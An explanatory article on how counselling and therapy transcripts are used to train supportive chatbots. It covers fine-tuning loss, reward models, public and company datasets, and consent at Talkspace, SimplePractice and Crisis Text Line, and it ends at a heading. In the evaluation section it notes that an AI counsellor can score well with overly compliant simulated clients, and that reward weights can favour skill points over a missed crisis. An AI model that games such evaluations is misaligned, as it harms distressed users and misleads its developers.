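# Counselling and therapy transcripts as training data for supportive AI

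## How can a therapy transcript shape what an AI says?

A session transcript is a word-for-word record of what a client and a therapist said or typed to each other. AI developers use real and imitation transcripts to teach language models how to respond to people in distress. A language model is a program that continues a text by estimating which word is likely to come next, and a chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to answer users. Transcripts appeal to developers because they show how a therapist responds when a client cries, changes the subject or complains that the sessions aren't helping, which textbooks mostly leave out.

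A supportive AI system should attend to what the person has told it, ask before advising, avoid doing harm, and direct people to human help when they need it. Similarly, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the model should recognise distress, de-escalate, avoid affirming delusional beliefs, and guide people towards professional care where appropriate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds that the model should recognise risk that becomes visible only over many messages. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) lists four harmful failures in a therapy chatbot: giving medical opinions or recommending drugs, failing to address a crisis, failing to address abuse, and failing to address a client's inability to manage daily life.

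Some companies and researchers build chatbots specifically for therapy, such as Therabot, but many people use a general chatbot they already have. In February 2026, one in ten US adults reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share is higher among young people. In a RAND Corporation survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought such help from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. How a general chatbot learned to respond therefore matters at least as much as how a specialist one did.

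### How therapists work and how researchers measure it

Talk therapy comes in several schools. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. "Third-wave" therapies add mindfulness and acceptance, while psychodynamic and relational therapists look for patterns in a client's past and present relationships. Motivational interviewing, common in work on drinking and drug use, draws out the client's own reasons for change. Many therapists mix these. Pullmann, Rouvere and colleagues (2025), in *Message-Based vs Video-Based Psychotherapy for Depression*, cite figures for 1,599 therapists on a digital platform, of whom 61.0% offered CBT, 40.3% third-wave methods and 25.5% psychodynamic or relational work. The percentages total more than 100% because some therapists offered more than one approach. A large collection of transcripts will therefore contain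 quite different but respectable replies to similar remarks.

Researchers judge therapy in at least three ways, which can give different results. One is an outcome measure, a questionnaire that tracks whether the client improves. The PHQ-9, the usual one for depression, has nine items that the client scores from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. Pullmann and colleagues counted a client as having responded to treatment if the score fell by at least half or, where scores were missing, if the therapist rated the client much improved. They counted a client as being in remission if the score fell below 5.

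Alliance is the bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Fidelity is how closely and how skilfully the therapist follows the method. Huang and colleagues split it into adherence, meaning that the therapist delivers the components the method prescribes, and competence, meaning how well the therapist fits them to the individual client. For CBT, the standard instrument is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, on which trained raters score eleven skills from 0 to 6. Raters agree only moderately (reliability was 0.59 in the original study), so even experts with a rubric differ a fair amount about what good CBT looks like.

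A therapist can score well on fidelity even when the client does not improve, and many sessions have no fidelity score. In the trial by Pullmann and colleagues, 76 licensed therapists treated 850 adults and nobody monitored fidelity, which is normal in a study of therapy under ordinary conditions.

### Four kinds of record

Therapy leaves several sorts of paper trail, and public argument about "therapy data" often runs them together.

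Session transcripts are the fullest form of this data. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DiaCBT*, collected CBT sessions from the American Psychological Association's website and a textbook, and these averaged about 280 utterances each. But a transcript of speech still leaves out tone of voice, pauses and facial expressions.

A message log from text therapy loses much less than a transcript of a spoken session, because the therapy itself took place in writing. Client and therapist write when it suits them; in the trial by Pullmann and colleagues, therapists replied between 15 minutes and 14 hours after a message. Developers don't need to transcribe the log, and its format is already close to that of a chatbot conversation. Below, "session transcript" includes these logs, though their pace is closer to correspondence than to spoken conversation.

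The progress note is the clinician's summary for the medical record, covering matters such as diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan and progress. It contains little or none of the therapist's wording. But some therapists now use AI to draft notes from transcripts, so a spoken session that might once have left only a summary is first transcribed verbatim. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (2026) describes a tool at Talkspace, a US online therapy company, that takes a video or audio transcript or a message log, removes identifying details, and has a language model draft the note. The therapist must make at least one edit before submitting it. Therapists produced more than 286,000 notes this way in about a year.

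The last of the four is the clinician's private notes, which US law calls psychotherapy notes and protects more strictly than the rest of the file. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 164.501 Definitions*, limits the term to notes that document or analyse what people said in a counselling session and that the clinician keeps apart from the medical record. The term excludes session times, test results and summaries of diagnosis or progress. These notes may be the most sensitive of the four, but they are poor material for teaching a chatbot to talk because they contain a therapist's thoughts about a conversation rather than the conversation itself.

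### Four uses of a transcript

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Developers train the model to predict the words in an enormous body of text. Pretraining treats a therapy transcript like any other text and gives the client's words the same weight as the therapist's.

There is little sign that transcripts have much effect during pretraining, mainly because there are so few of them. Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models*, note that many clients are reluctant to have sessions recorded and that the available datasets are often small. Bredgaard, Trinhammer and Bassignana (2025), in *The Language of Attachment*, tested continued pretraining on RoBERTa, a small older model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it further on about 565,000 words and word-pieces from three collections of counselling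 sessions and clinical interviews, then had it classify clients' attachment styles (roughly, how a person handles closeness) from their speech. It did no better than the original model, with 59.4% accuracy against 59.9% on the longest inputs. This task does not directly measure how a chatbot would respond. But the best version came after the first of twenty rounds of training, which suggests that the model soon learned what it could from such a small collection.

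Supervised fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining. The developer trains an existing model to reproduce example responses, here the therapist's turns. *coTherapist* (Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty, 2026) describes an assistant for clinicians built from a model with one billion parameters. Further pretraining on textbooks gave the model accurate clinical vocabulary and a lecturing tone. Fine-tuning on therapist turns from recorded dialogues then gave it a warm, first-person voice but reduced its factual detail somewhat. These are the team's own descriptions of the outputs, but they fit what each kind of training optimises.

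What fine-tuning optimises can be put in one line. The loss is the number that training tries to make small:

L = − Σ log p(therapist turn | conversation so far)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the words the therapist actually used, given everything before them, and the sum runs over all the therapist's turns. Zhou and colleagues trained their *DiaCBT* model on this quantity, with a label added for the therapist's strategy. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) gives the formula without this label, broken down token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

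In an invented exchange, a therapist asks what brings the client in, the client answers that she has not slept since her father died, and the therapist replies, "That sounds lonely." The client's turn is context for predicting the reply but adds no term to the training loss. Suppose the untrained model gives the opening question a probability of 0.1. In the reply, it gives "That" 0.2, then "sounds" 0.5, then "lonely" 0.05, because it rated "exhausting" more likely. The product of these three is 0.005. With natural logarithms, the opening question adds 2.30 to the loss and the reply adds 5.30, for a total of 7.60.

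Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded words more likely. If the probability of "lonely" rises from 0.05 to 0.4, the probability of the whole reply rises to 0.04, its contribution to the loss drops to 3.22, and the total loss drops to 5.52, so the model has improved by this measure. "That sounds exhausting" might have been just as kind, and a question about how she was coping might have been more useful to her, but neither would have lowered the loss.

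The formula also doesn't include what happened to the client. The loss on this exchange before training is 7.60 whether she recovered or gave up on therapy the next day, and in either case training rewards the model for resembling the recorded therapist.

In Pullmann and colleagues' trial, 144 of the 303 clients who began with message therapy and filled in the week 12 questionnaire had responded to treatment. A developer who fine-tuned a model on all 303 message logs would also be training it to imitate the replies sent to the 159 clients who had not responded. Longer logs would have more influence on the model because they contain more therapist turns. The trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, so its logs would probably contain few examples of the situation in which a chatbot's reply matters most.

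None of this makes the 159 logs bad examples, since some clients would not have improved with any therapist. Some of the 144 would also have improved without therapy. Pullmann and colleagues cite a 23% rate of remission within three months among adults with untreated major depression. A developer can select transcripts by outcome or expert rating before training, but this selection has to happen outside the training loss. Fine-tuning on transcripts is a good idea to the extent that the recorded therapists are worth copying and the qualities that make them so appear in their words.

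Preference training seems to offer a way around this, since it pushes the model towards responses that somebody judged better. The developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to score responses by learning from comparisons between them, then trains the chatbot to score well. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) describes a dataset of such comparisons for counselling. Two professional therapists checked 200 of them and agreed with each other on 174. The judgments don't have to involve transcripts. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal responses and rate the model's outputs, and found that they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

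When transcripts are used, a model can still end up being rewarded for resembling the counsellor. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses drawn from real and synthetic CBT cases. In each pair, the "chosen" response is the counsellor's own line from the case, and the "rejected" one comes from a language model instructed to include a subtle fault, such as judging the client or not listening. Three licensed practitioners, shown 200 pairs, preferred the counsellor's line in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. This is good evidence that the counsellor's line is better than a deliberately flawed one, but not that it is better than a good alternative. A reward model trained on such pairs would have little basis for making that second comparison.

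Huang and colleagues did not use the recorded reply and instead rewarded fidelity to CBT. A small model held ten-turn conversations with simulated clients, and a second language model scored each conversation on nine of the CBT rating scale's skills, with a deduction for each of the four safety failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, experts' average skill rating rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the rate of safety violations they found fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The weights are a little surprising, because each safety failure deducts 0.1 while one extra point on a single skill's 0–6 scale adds about 0.17, so slightly better agenda-setting can outweigh a missed crisis. Higher fidelity also doesn't show that the model can relieve depression, because the clients were simulated.

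Simulated clients also belong to the fourth use of transcripts, evaluation. Real sessions can be used to check automated scoring. Huang and colleagues, for example, used 133 clinician-led sessions to confirm that their scoring model could separate good sessions from poor ones. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) also describes earlier systems that modelled simulated clients on real motivational interviewing transcripts, or on profiles drawn from real sessions, and then had an AI counsellor talk to them. This has the serious advantage of sparing real people from exposure to an untested system. But the simulated clients are too easy to help. Sabour, NG and colleagues (2026) report in *PatientAct* that current ones disclose too readily, accept a therapist's reframing without resistance and resolve their core problem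 within a single session. An AI counsellor can therefore do well with them by giving replies that a real client would have argued with.

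## Which transcripts exist, and who trains on them?

Transcripts of real sessions would be the obvious way to correct for simulated clients who are too easy to help, but outside researchers can get only a few thousand of them. Most of the rest belong to companies that provide therapy or sell software to therapists. Much of what outsiders know about these companies' transcripts comes from what chief executives have told investors and journalists.

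### Research and teaching collections

Alexander Street, an academic publisher, sells one of the best-known collections of real session transcripts, which it intended for human learners. *Counseling and Psychotherapy Transcripts, Client Narratives, and Reference Works* (McAuliffe, 2008), a white paper for the publisher, recommended the transcripts to trainee counsellors, who could learn by following their example. Fine-tuning a chatbot on them applies the same idea, but the licence may not cover a commercial product. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the licence for its transcripts as limited to research, education and other strictly non-commercial uses. Universities buy access for their own members. Montana State University Library's *Counseling and Psychotherapy Transcripts Volume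 I*, for example, is open to users who are on the campus network or log in through it.

Alexander Street's *Counseling & Therapy Collections* advertises 6,000 transcripts in two volumes, while another of the publisher's brochures puts the same series at more than 4,500. The number of people matters more. After removing group and family sessions, Chen and colleagues had 1,610 sessions from 37 clients, or about 44 sessions each. The therapists' names are unknown, but each client probably kept the same one throughout, so a model fine-tuned on all 243,407 speaking turns would be imitating a few dozen therapists at most.

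Other collections are free to download but further from real therapy. AnnoMI, which Wu and colleagues released in 2022, contains 133 conversations transcribed from online videos that demonstrate motivational interviewing. Some of the videos deliberately show it done badly, which makes the collection useful for testing whether a scoring model can distinguish good counselling from bad.

Liu and colleagues (2023) made Psych8k to train a model called ChatCounselor. They used GPT-4 to convert 260 recorded sessions, each about an hour long, into 8,187 pairs of client queries and counsellor answers. The problems come from real clients, but much of the wording is GPT-4's. Each pair also stands alone, so training on them gives a model no examples of how a session develops.

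MentalChat16K (Xu et al., 2025) contains 6,338 pairs that a language model produced by paraphrasing 378 transcripts of coaches talking with people caring for a dying relative. The other 9,775 pairs, about 61% of the total, are synthetic.

Qi and colleagues (2025) used role-play instead of real clients to build KokoroChat. Trained counsellors typed to each other in Japanese, and the one acting as the client afterwards rated the other. With 6,589 dialogues, the corpus is larger than most collections of real sessions.

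| Collection | Size | Medium and language | Who is speaking | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Street | 4,500 to 6,000 transcripts advertised | Transcribed speech, English | Real clients and therapists | Subscription or purchase, non-commercial use |
| AnnoMI | 133 conversations | Transcribed video, English | People demonstrating good and bad motivational interviewing | Public download |
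| Psych8k | 8,187 pairs from 260 sessions | Speech reworded by GPT-4, English | Real clients and counsellors, reworded | Public download |
| MentalChat16K | 16,113 pairs, of which 6,338 come from real conversations | Paraphrased speech and synthetic text, English | Coaches and family carers; the rest is synthetic | Public download |
| KokoroChat | 6,589 dialogues | Typed chat, Japanese | Trained counsellors in both roles | Public download |

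Alexander Street's collection is the only one of the five that consists of real sessions in their original words, and the only one that researchers have to pay for.

### Recordings from ordinary practice

Researchers once had to persuade clinics to record sessions and then pay people to transcribe them. Mor Naim, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets* that smart devices and automatic speech recognition have removed most of that labour. Therapists also now have a reason of their own to record sessions, because AI note-drafting tools need a transcript.

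Kaiser Permanente, a large US insurer and healthcare provider, announced in 2024 that it was introducing a tool of this kind called Abridge. According to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), Abridge records entire appointments, including mental health sessions. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser social worker in Oakland who has chosen not to use it, told The Markup that managers often recommend it to colleagues who are in trouble over late paperwork. She is a union steward who bargains with Kaiser, so this is one side's account, but a therapist with a full caseload does have a reason to use the tool.

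Companies that manage therapists' practices are another source. ClearHealthCosts reports that Alma, Grow and Rula are collecting large amounts of therapy data, including transcripts and session notes. Some clients may also be selling recordings of their sessions, since WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* includes a warning to ask the therapist before recording and to be careful about uploading sessions for money.

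This does not show that a chatbot has been trained on the recordings. A transcript made to produce a note can become training data only if somebody keeps it and decides to reuse it.

The best-documented collection of this sort comes from Eleos Health, whose software drafts notes and gives therapists feedback on their sessions. Mor Naim and colleagues, a team that included Eleos staff, studied 22,337 recordings the company collected from 50 US behavioural health programmes between June 2020 and January 2024. Eleos transcribed the recordings and removed identifying details before the researchers saw them. The recordings averaged 45 minutes, or about 17,000 hours in total.

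A good deal of the transcript data isn't usable. Reviewers read parts of 100 randomly chosen transcripts and found 46 with few or no errors, 36 with clear errors and 18 that needed a closer look. The most common error, in about 15 of the 100, was confusion over who was speaking. This is worse for supervised fine-tuning than a misheard word, because swapped speaker labels train the model to talk like the client.

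One published figure suggests the labelling problem could be larger. Mor Naim and colleagues counted 8,393,775 nouns in the clients' speech and 32,591 in the therapists', a ratio of about 257 to 1. Therapists talk less than clients, but not by that much. The second figure may count something else, such as distinct nouns, or the software may have attributed much of the therapists' speech to clients. A developer would want to find out before training on the data.

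Many of the files were not therapy. The recorder had picked up answering machines, a rap song and a conversation between two clinicians about their clients. A quarter of the files came from organisations other than public clinics, such as universities running mock sessions. The team excluded these, took a random sample of 850 of the remaining transcripts and used Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to identify the treatment sessions. The model accepted 737 and rejected 113. It probably accepted too many. Of 44 transcripts on which two human raters agreed, it accepted 33, including seven that the raters had rejected. Most of its mistakes were case-management calls, in which a worker arranges services for a client.

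In this study, Claude sorted the transcripts but was not trained on them. The team used it through an Amazon service that neither stored the text nor used it for training. Chen and colleagues likewise used GPT-4o-mini to score empathy and other qualities in the Alexander Street sessions, through a service that does not train on what customers submit. Public discussion of "AI and therapy transcripts" often misses the difference between processing transcripts with a model and training a model on them. A company can run every session it holds through a language model to write notes without changing how any chatbot responds.

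### Companies that build chatbots

Talkspace makes the largest specific claim. It told investors at a J.P. Morgan healthcare conference in January 2025 that its data bank held 8 billion words, 140 million messages, 6.2 million assessments and 4.3 million "psych notes", along with diagnoses, treatment plans and clients' ratings of therapists (Talkspace, 2025). The Eleos recordings average 2.17 words a second, including silences. At that rate, 8 billion words would fill about a million hours, roughly 60 times the Eleos collection. This is an upper estimate, because some of the words may be in notes rather than conversations.

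Talkspace first described its data bank as a way to analyse redacted session transcripts and map how treatment unfolds. By the summer of 2025 it was building language models from its de-identified records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs*. It launched the resulting chatbot, Tee, in June 2026 for users aged 18 and over. Tee costs $19.99 a month after a free week. Jon Cohen, the chief executive, says that Tee is "not a clinician". If Tee detects certain risks, such as suicide or delusion, it passes the conversation to a human clinician.

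On an earnings call in February, recorded in Talkspace's *Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026), Cohen said that Tee's model was "trained and fine-tuned" on the company's "massive mental health data set". According to a profile by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the training material consists of some 450 million pieces of data, including diagnoses, interventions, treatment goals and appointment notes. Talkspace's *A private place to talk about anything, at any time*, written for consumers, describes Tee as "Trained on science-backed therapy skills".

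These statements don't specify whether therapists' messages were used as example responses. This matters a lot for how Tee talks, because coTherapist got its warmer voice from therapists' turns rather than textbooks. Training on diagnoses and notes would presumably be more like training on textbooks.

The figure of 450 million doesn't settle the matter either. Excluding the word count, the items Talkspace listed in January 2025 add up to about 160 million, so the larger figure must count something else. Without a data sheet I can only guess, but a company with 140 million therapy messages probably wouldn't leave them out of a conversational model. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court* also reports that the company told investors the data bank was for a companion chatbot.

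Uses of the messages other than chatbots are better documented. Talkspace's *AI supports high-quality, human-first care* lists several published studies, including one that trained a model to spot suicidal content in clients' messages. On single sentences, the model had an area under the curve of about 0.83, meaning that it would rank a risky sentence above a safe one about 83% of the time. Cohen told investors that the company could "predict suicide" with 86% accuracy. He may have meant a later model, but recognising suicidal language is much easier than predicting a suicide.

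Universal Health Services (2026), a US hospital operator, became the data bank's new owner when it completed its purchase of Talkspace on 17 August 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Universal Health Services closes $835M Talkspace acquisition* reports that the price was $835 million and that Talkspace keeps its brand and structure. The hospital operator's chief executive told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company wants the chatbot to be part of a wider range of mental health care. The supply of data is still growing. In the first half of 2026, Talkspace's therapists held 933,000 sessions with clients covered by insurance or employee assistance plans.

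Talkspace could also influence other organizations' AI without sharing any transcripts, by licensing its models. When an analyst asked in August 2025 about licensing them to others, Cohen replied "any and all of the above, depending on what happens", according to Behavioral Health Business' *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs* (2025). A hospital or insurer that licensed such a model would get any patterns it had learned from Talkspace's therapists, but could not inspect the sessions.

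Slingshot AI has disclosed less about its data. The company launched its chatbot, Ash, in July 2025 with $93 million in funding. In Healthcare Brew's *As AI therapy grows, clinicians try to chart a path forward*, co-founder Daniel Reid Cahn said the underlying model includes "hundreds of thousands of hours" of clinical conversations. Even 200,000 hours, the lowest reading of that figure, would be about twelve times the Eleos collection. Ash's website, as quoted by ClearHealthCosts, calls the material "proprietary expert data". Neither description identifies the clinics or platforms that supplied the conversations, or gives the share that were real therapy rather than role play. The Eleos recordings also give reason to ask about quality, since not every recorded hour is usable therapy.

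Lyra Health, which provides mental health care through employers, is even vaguer about data. It describes its chatbot as "built with clinicians" (Lyra Health, 2025), which could mean that clinicians wrote examples, rated outputs or only gave advice. The company introduced the chatbot first in its coaching programme, to help clients practise skills between sessions (Lyra Health, 2026). Some mental health chatbots may not be trained on therapy transcripts.

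Two other companies are known mainly for analysing sessions. ieso provides typed CBT to National Health Service patients in England, and Ewbank and colleagues (2020) used roughly 90,000 of its session transcripts to study which kinds of therapist remark were associated with better results. Lyssn, a US company, sells software that scores recorded sessions for fidelity so that supervisors can give feedback. Both show that a company can build a business or research programme on transcripts without having a chatbot imitate the therapists.

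### What is missing

The most serious gap in the collections that researchers can get is outcome data. Chen and colleagues list "client outcomes" among their measures, but these cover how much clients disclosed and which emotions they expressed during the session, not whether anyone's depression lifted. The Alexander Street transcripts also lack reliable information on which method the therapist was using, so a developer couldn't easily select the good CBT sessions even with an expert's help. In the Eleos set, each transcript came with a date, an organisation, random ID numbers for client and therapist, and whether they met in person, by video or by phone. KokoroChat has ratings, but they come from counsellors who were playing the role of client.

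Talkspace holds questionnaires as well as messages, which would let a developer choose training examples by whether the client improved. These records are in private hands. One of the studies on Talkspace's website followed 173 clients with distressing physical symptoms through eight weeks of message therapy. About 42% improved, and they wrote differently from those who did not.

The range of languages is narrow too. About 98% of the Eleos transcripts were in English. The remaining 2%, fewer than 450 transcripts, were spread across seventeen other languages, and some of those may be mislabelled because the team identified languages automatically from noisy text. KokoroChat adds counselling conversations in Japanese. Developers of chatbots in most other languages will have to translate existing transcripts or collect new ones, and a translated session still carries American assumptions about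 family, privacy and what a therapist is for.

Coverage of severe illness is harder to judge. The Eleos recordings came from community mental health clinics, which treat people with severe conditions, but the transcripts didn't include diagnoses. Talkspace treats outpatients remotely, so its data bank probably contains few conversations with people too unwell to live at home. Talkspace's new owner does treat such people, in more than 300 inpatient facilities.

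Some sessions are never recorded. Clients and therapists could opt out of Eleos's processing, and at Kaiser some therapists, like Marcucci-Morris, decline to record. The clients who refuse are unlikely to be a random sample, because somebody in a custody dispute or afraid of a violent partner has more to lose from a verbatim record than somebody who wants help with exam nerves. If clients like these refuse more often, transcripts are scarcest for the conversations in which a careless reply could do the most damage, and collecting more of them in the same way won't fill the gap.

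## What did clients and therapists agree to?

Under informed consent, the usual standard in medicine and research, clients must be told what will happen to the recording and who will use it (disclosure), understand what they are told (understanding), and be able to refuse without losing something they need (voluntariness). They agree to a particular use rather than to whatever the company thinks of later (specificity), and they can change their mind (withdrawal). For example, a client who lets her therapist keep a transcript for the file has not agreed to its use in training a chatbot.

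Consent forms do a poor job of securing informed, voluntary consent. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, says in Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* that people scroll through the forms, don't read them or feel pressured to agree. Whether US law requires a signed authorisation is a separate question. Companies and clients have made at least four kinds of arrangement, each with a different shortcoming.

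### Terms of service

Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to use chat transcripts and audio and video communication to "build, modify, and develop new products". Talkspace advises anyone uncomfortable with how it uses information not to use the service. Proof News found that EU residents can opt out of some processing but US residents have no similar option. They can ask Talkspace to delete their data by emailing a form and a copy of their photo identification.

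A client could learn from one row of a long table in Talkspace's policy that the company makes products out of transcripts, but not that one of them might be a chatbot. The policy describes machine learning as a way to match clients with therapists, advise the therapists and draft their notes. Talkspace last updated this version in July 2025, and was building its own language models that summer.

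Clients also accept a separate document, Talkspace's *Informed Consent* (2026), by clicking "Create account". In it, they acknowledge that Talkspace keeps a transcript in their medical record to support the provider's evaluation and treatment plan. The form doesn't mention product development or AI training, so a client who read only this form would think the transcript was for her therapist.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce profile of Talkspace describes the data behind its chatbot, Tee, as anonymised interactions that users "had consented to share", but doesn't explain how they consented. An earlier study shows one form consent has taken at Talkspace. Malgaroli, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Health Care Work With Anxiety and Depression*, analysed the messages of 1,640 Talkspace clients and report that all patients and clinicians gave informed consent to research "as part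 of the user agreement". Cornell University's ethics board did approve the study.

Consent is even less specific because the agreement can change after the client has talked. In 2022 Talkspace's chief legal officer told three US senators that the company used treatment data strictly "for therapeutic purposes". That June, according to the Mozilla Foundation, Talkspace replaced the term "psychotherapy notes" in its policy with "chat data". Policy changes normally apply as soon as the company posts them, and the policy doesn't distinguish messages sent before a change from those sent after it. People who use the chatbot get better terms. In its *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), Talkspace promises to notify them in the app or by email before it uses their data in a significantly different way, and to get explicit permission before it sends personal information to outside AI services.

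### A default in the software

SimplePractice sells practice-management software to therapists, including an AI tool called Note Taker that transcribes sessions and drafts notes. The company used to delete each transcript after seven days, or sooner if the therapist signed the note. In mid-June 2026 it began keeping de-identified copies. It keeps them for therapists who already used Note Taker only if they opt in, and for those who start using it later unless they opt out.

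SimplePractice explains its use of transcripts in more detail than most companies do. In its *Transcript retention FAQs*, it promises to remove the identifiers listed in US health privacy rules, break the link between transcript, client and therapist, and never sell the text. Staff use the transcripts to check the drafted notes and improve the instructions given to the AI. The model comes from Anthropic and runs on Amazon's servers, and neither company may train on the data. SimplePractice says it is not training a model itself or building an AI therapist. If that is true, its use of the transcripts is closer to quality control than to fine-tuning.

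The trouble is that clients have no setting of their own, and only their therapist can exclude them or a particular session. SimplePractice left existing users out to avoid automatically changing what they had signed up for, which is a good reason, but those users are therapists. If a therapist turns on Note Taker in July, a client they have seen for six years is in the scheme by default. The company offers a guide for clients and a sample consent form, and tells therapists to ask a lawyer or licensing board whether their own forms need changing, but some clients will probably never hear about the scheme.

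SimplePractice protects a client's privacy by cutting the link between her and her transcript. After that, no one can withdraw the transcript, because staff can't find it to delete it. Therapists aren't paid for taking part.

In a brief quoted by ClearHealthCosts (2026), the Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group for therapists, argued that complying with privacy law doesn't mean clients understand that they may be contributing to commercial technology. It also argued that corporations are likely to see intimate disclosures as a source of money. Other clinicians feared that companies would use the transcripts to build AI therapists. SimplePractice replied in July that no AI system learns directly from session content and that it uses no transcripts to build a product that delivers therapy, so the fear of replacement goes beyond what the company has announced. The complaint about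 future uses is harder to answer, because SimplePractice says it wants to improve "existing and upcoming AI features" and its FAQs give no date for deleting the pool.

### Fifty dollars a session

The psychologist Jessica Jackson, who chairs the American Psychological Association's committee on mental health technology, told WHYY about a website that paid clients $50 for 45 minutes of clear audio from a therapy session. The buyer was anonymous and had hidden who owned the web domain. Jackson and her colleagues guessed that someone was training a language model.

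In some ways this is better consent than a click on "Create account". The client knows that a recording will be shared, chooses the session and gets paid. But she can't know who is buying the recording or why, and she has nobody to contact if she changes her mind. The money could also sway a client who is behind on rent.

Clients were taping sessions in secret, so their therapists had no say. Jackson doesn't object to recording as such. When she was a student, her supervisors listened to recordings of her sessions, but those clients had agreed to specific conditions, and only therapists in training could hear them.

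### A crisis line and its spin-off

Crisis Text Line is a US non-profit whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (Reierson, 2024), written by a former volunteer, reports that the non-profit's website once promised researchers it would never share data for commercial use ("Never ever ever"), and that the promise was gone by the end of July 2017. Loris.ai, a for-profit company with the same chief executive as Crisis Text Line, was founded that November. In January 2018 it received a licence to use the helpline's de-identified conversations.

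Crisis Text Line, a mental health helpline, shared data with Loris, which made software to help customer service agents deal with customers' moods. Loris credited its AI to the analysis of nearly 200 million messages, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Politico reported the data sharing on 28 January 2022. Three days later, the helpline ended it and asked Loris to delete the data. Crisis Text Line said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020.

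The helpline argued that texters had consented, because it answered every first message with an automatic reply containing its terms. But someone texting in a crisis is in a very poor position to consider a contract. Porcaro (2022), in *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing*, asks readers to imagine a plainer reply, telling the texter that the conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a tool for other companies. The same test can be applied to the other arrangements. If a company would hesitate to send such a message, it probably expects its clients to object.

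Texters could have their data deleted by sending a codeword, if a counsellor told them about it. It was even less clear what the volunteers had agreed to. In July 2022, Reierson asked Crisis Text Line's legal department whether volunteers had consented to research on their words, and got no answer. Crisis Text Line first posted terms for volunteers that October, and they applied only from then on.

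### Why therapy makes consent difficult

Clients can find it hard to refuse a therapist who wants to record them. Michigan Public reported that Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, told her therapist she wanted to research an AI note-taker before agreeing to it. Halfway through that session, she realised that the therapist's iPad was already recording. She froze, then carried on talking, and only felt the full impact after she left. She later found another therapist. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker at Kaiser Permanente, told The Markup that when she was a patient there, her doctor announced the recording instead of asking. She refused, sensed the doctor's discomfort and later changed doctors. A new client with depression is unlikely to refuse if even someone who works in the system finds it this awkward.

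Therapists at Kaiser also told The Markup that the consent process leaves out where recordings go, how long they stay there and who can use them, partly because managers won't tell the therapists. Kaiser replied that it records nobody without their knowledge and consent, deletes recordings within 14 days and doesn't use the data to train AI models.

Most people are in a poor state to read terms when they sign up for therapy. Malgaroli and colleagues studied 820 health workers who started treatment on Talkspace in spring 2020, and 601 of them (73%) had moderate to severe anxiety or depression at the outset. The pandemic may have raised that figure, but excluding people with more serious suicidal thoughts may have lowered it. Anxious people can still be competent to consent, but they are more likely to click through the terms to reach a therapist.

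Talkspace takes clients from the age of 13 with a parent's authorisation, and the parent accepts the consent form. Under that form, the parent can't read the transcripts without the teenager's written permission, so the parent agrees to terms covering conversations they may never see. The form gives the teenager no separate say about the reuse of those conversations.

New York City hired Talkspace to treat teenagers. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy (2024) complained that the service asked minors questions that federal law bars schools and their vendors from asking without parental consent or an opt-out. Talkspace later agreed to amend its data policy with the city. As a contract customer, the city got a limit on data use that individual subscribers can't get. A city spokesman told Proof News that any use of the data other than providing the service "is prohibited".

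A client may spend months talking about her husband's drinking or her sister's abortion, though neither of them has agreed to anything. Talkspace's consent form requires clients to get their emergency contact's consent before sharing that person's name and phone number, but clients don't need anyone's consent to describe other people in therapy. Therapy would be impossible if they had to ask their relatives first, so the traditional safeguard is that the therapist keeps what the client says confidential. Reusing transcripts weakens that safeguard, and a better consent form for the client can't restore it, because her husband isn't there to read the form.

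Therapists have their own interests in how a transcript is used. A model fine-tuned on it imitates the therapist and may become part of a product that competes with her. A union representing Kaiser therapists went on strike in March 2026 after the company refused to rule out replacing them with AI. Therapists' consent can be as minimal as clients' consent, as the Talkspace user agreement shows. When an employer's lawyers obtained one client's Talkspace messages for a court case, her therapist told Proof News that she was shocked by how much the lawyers had.

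### What the professions require

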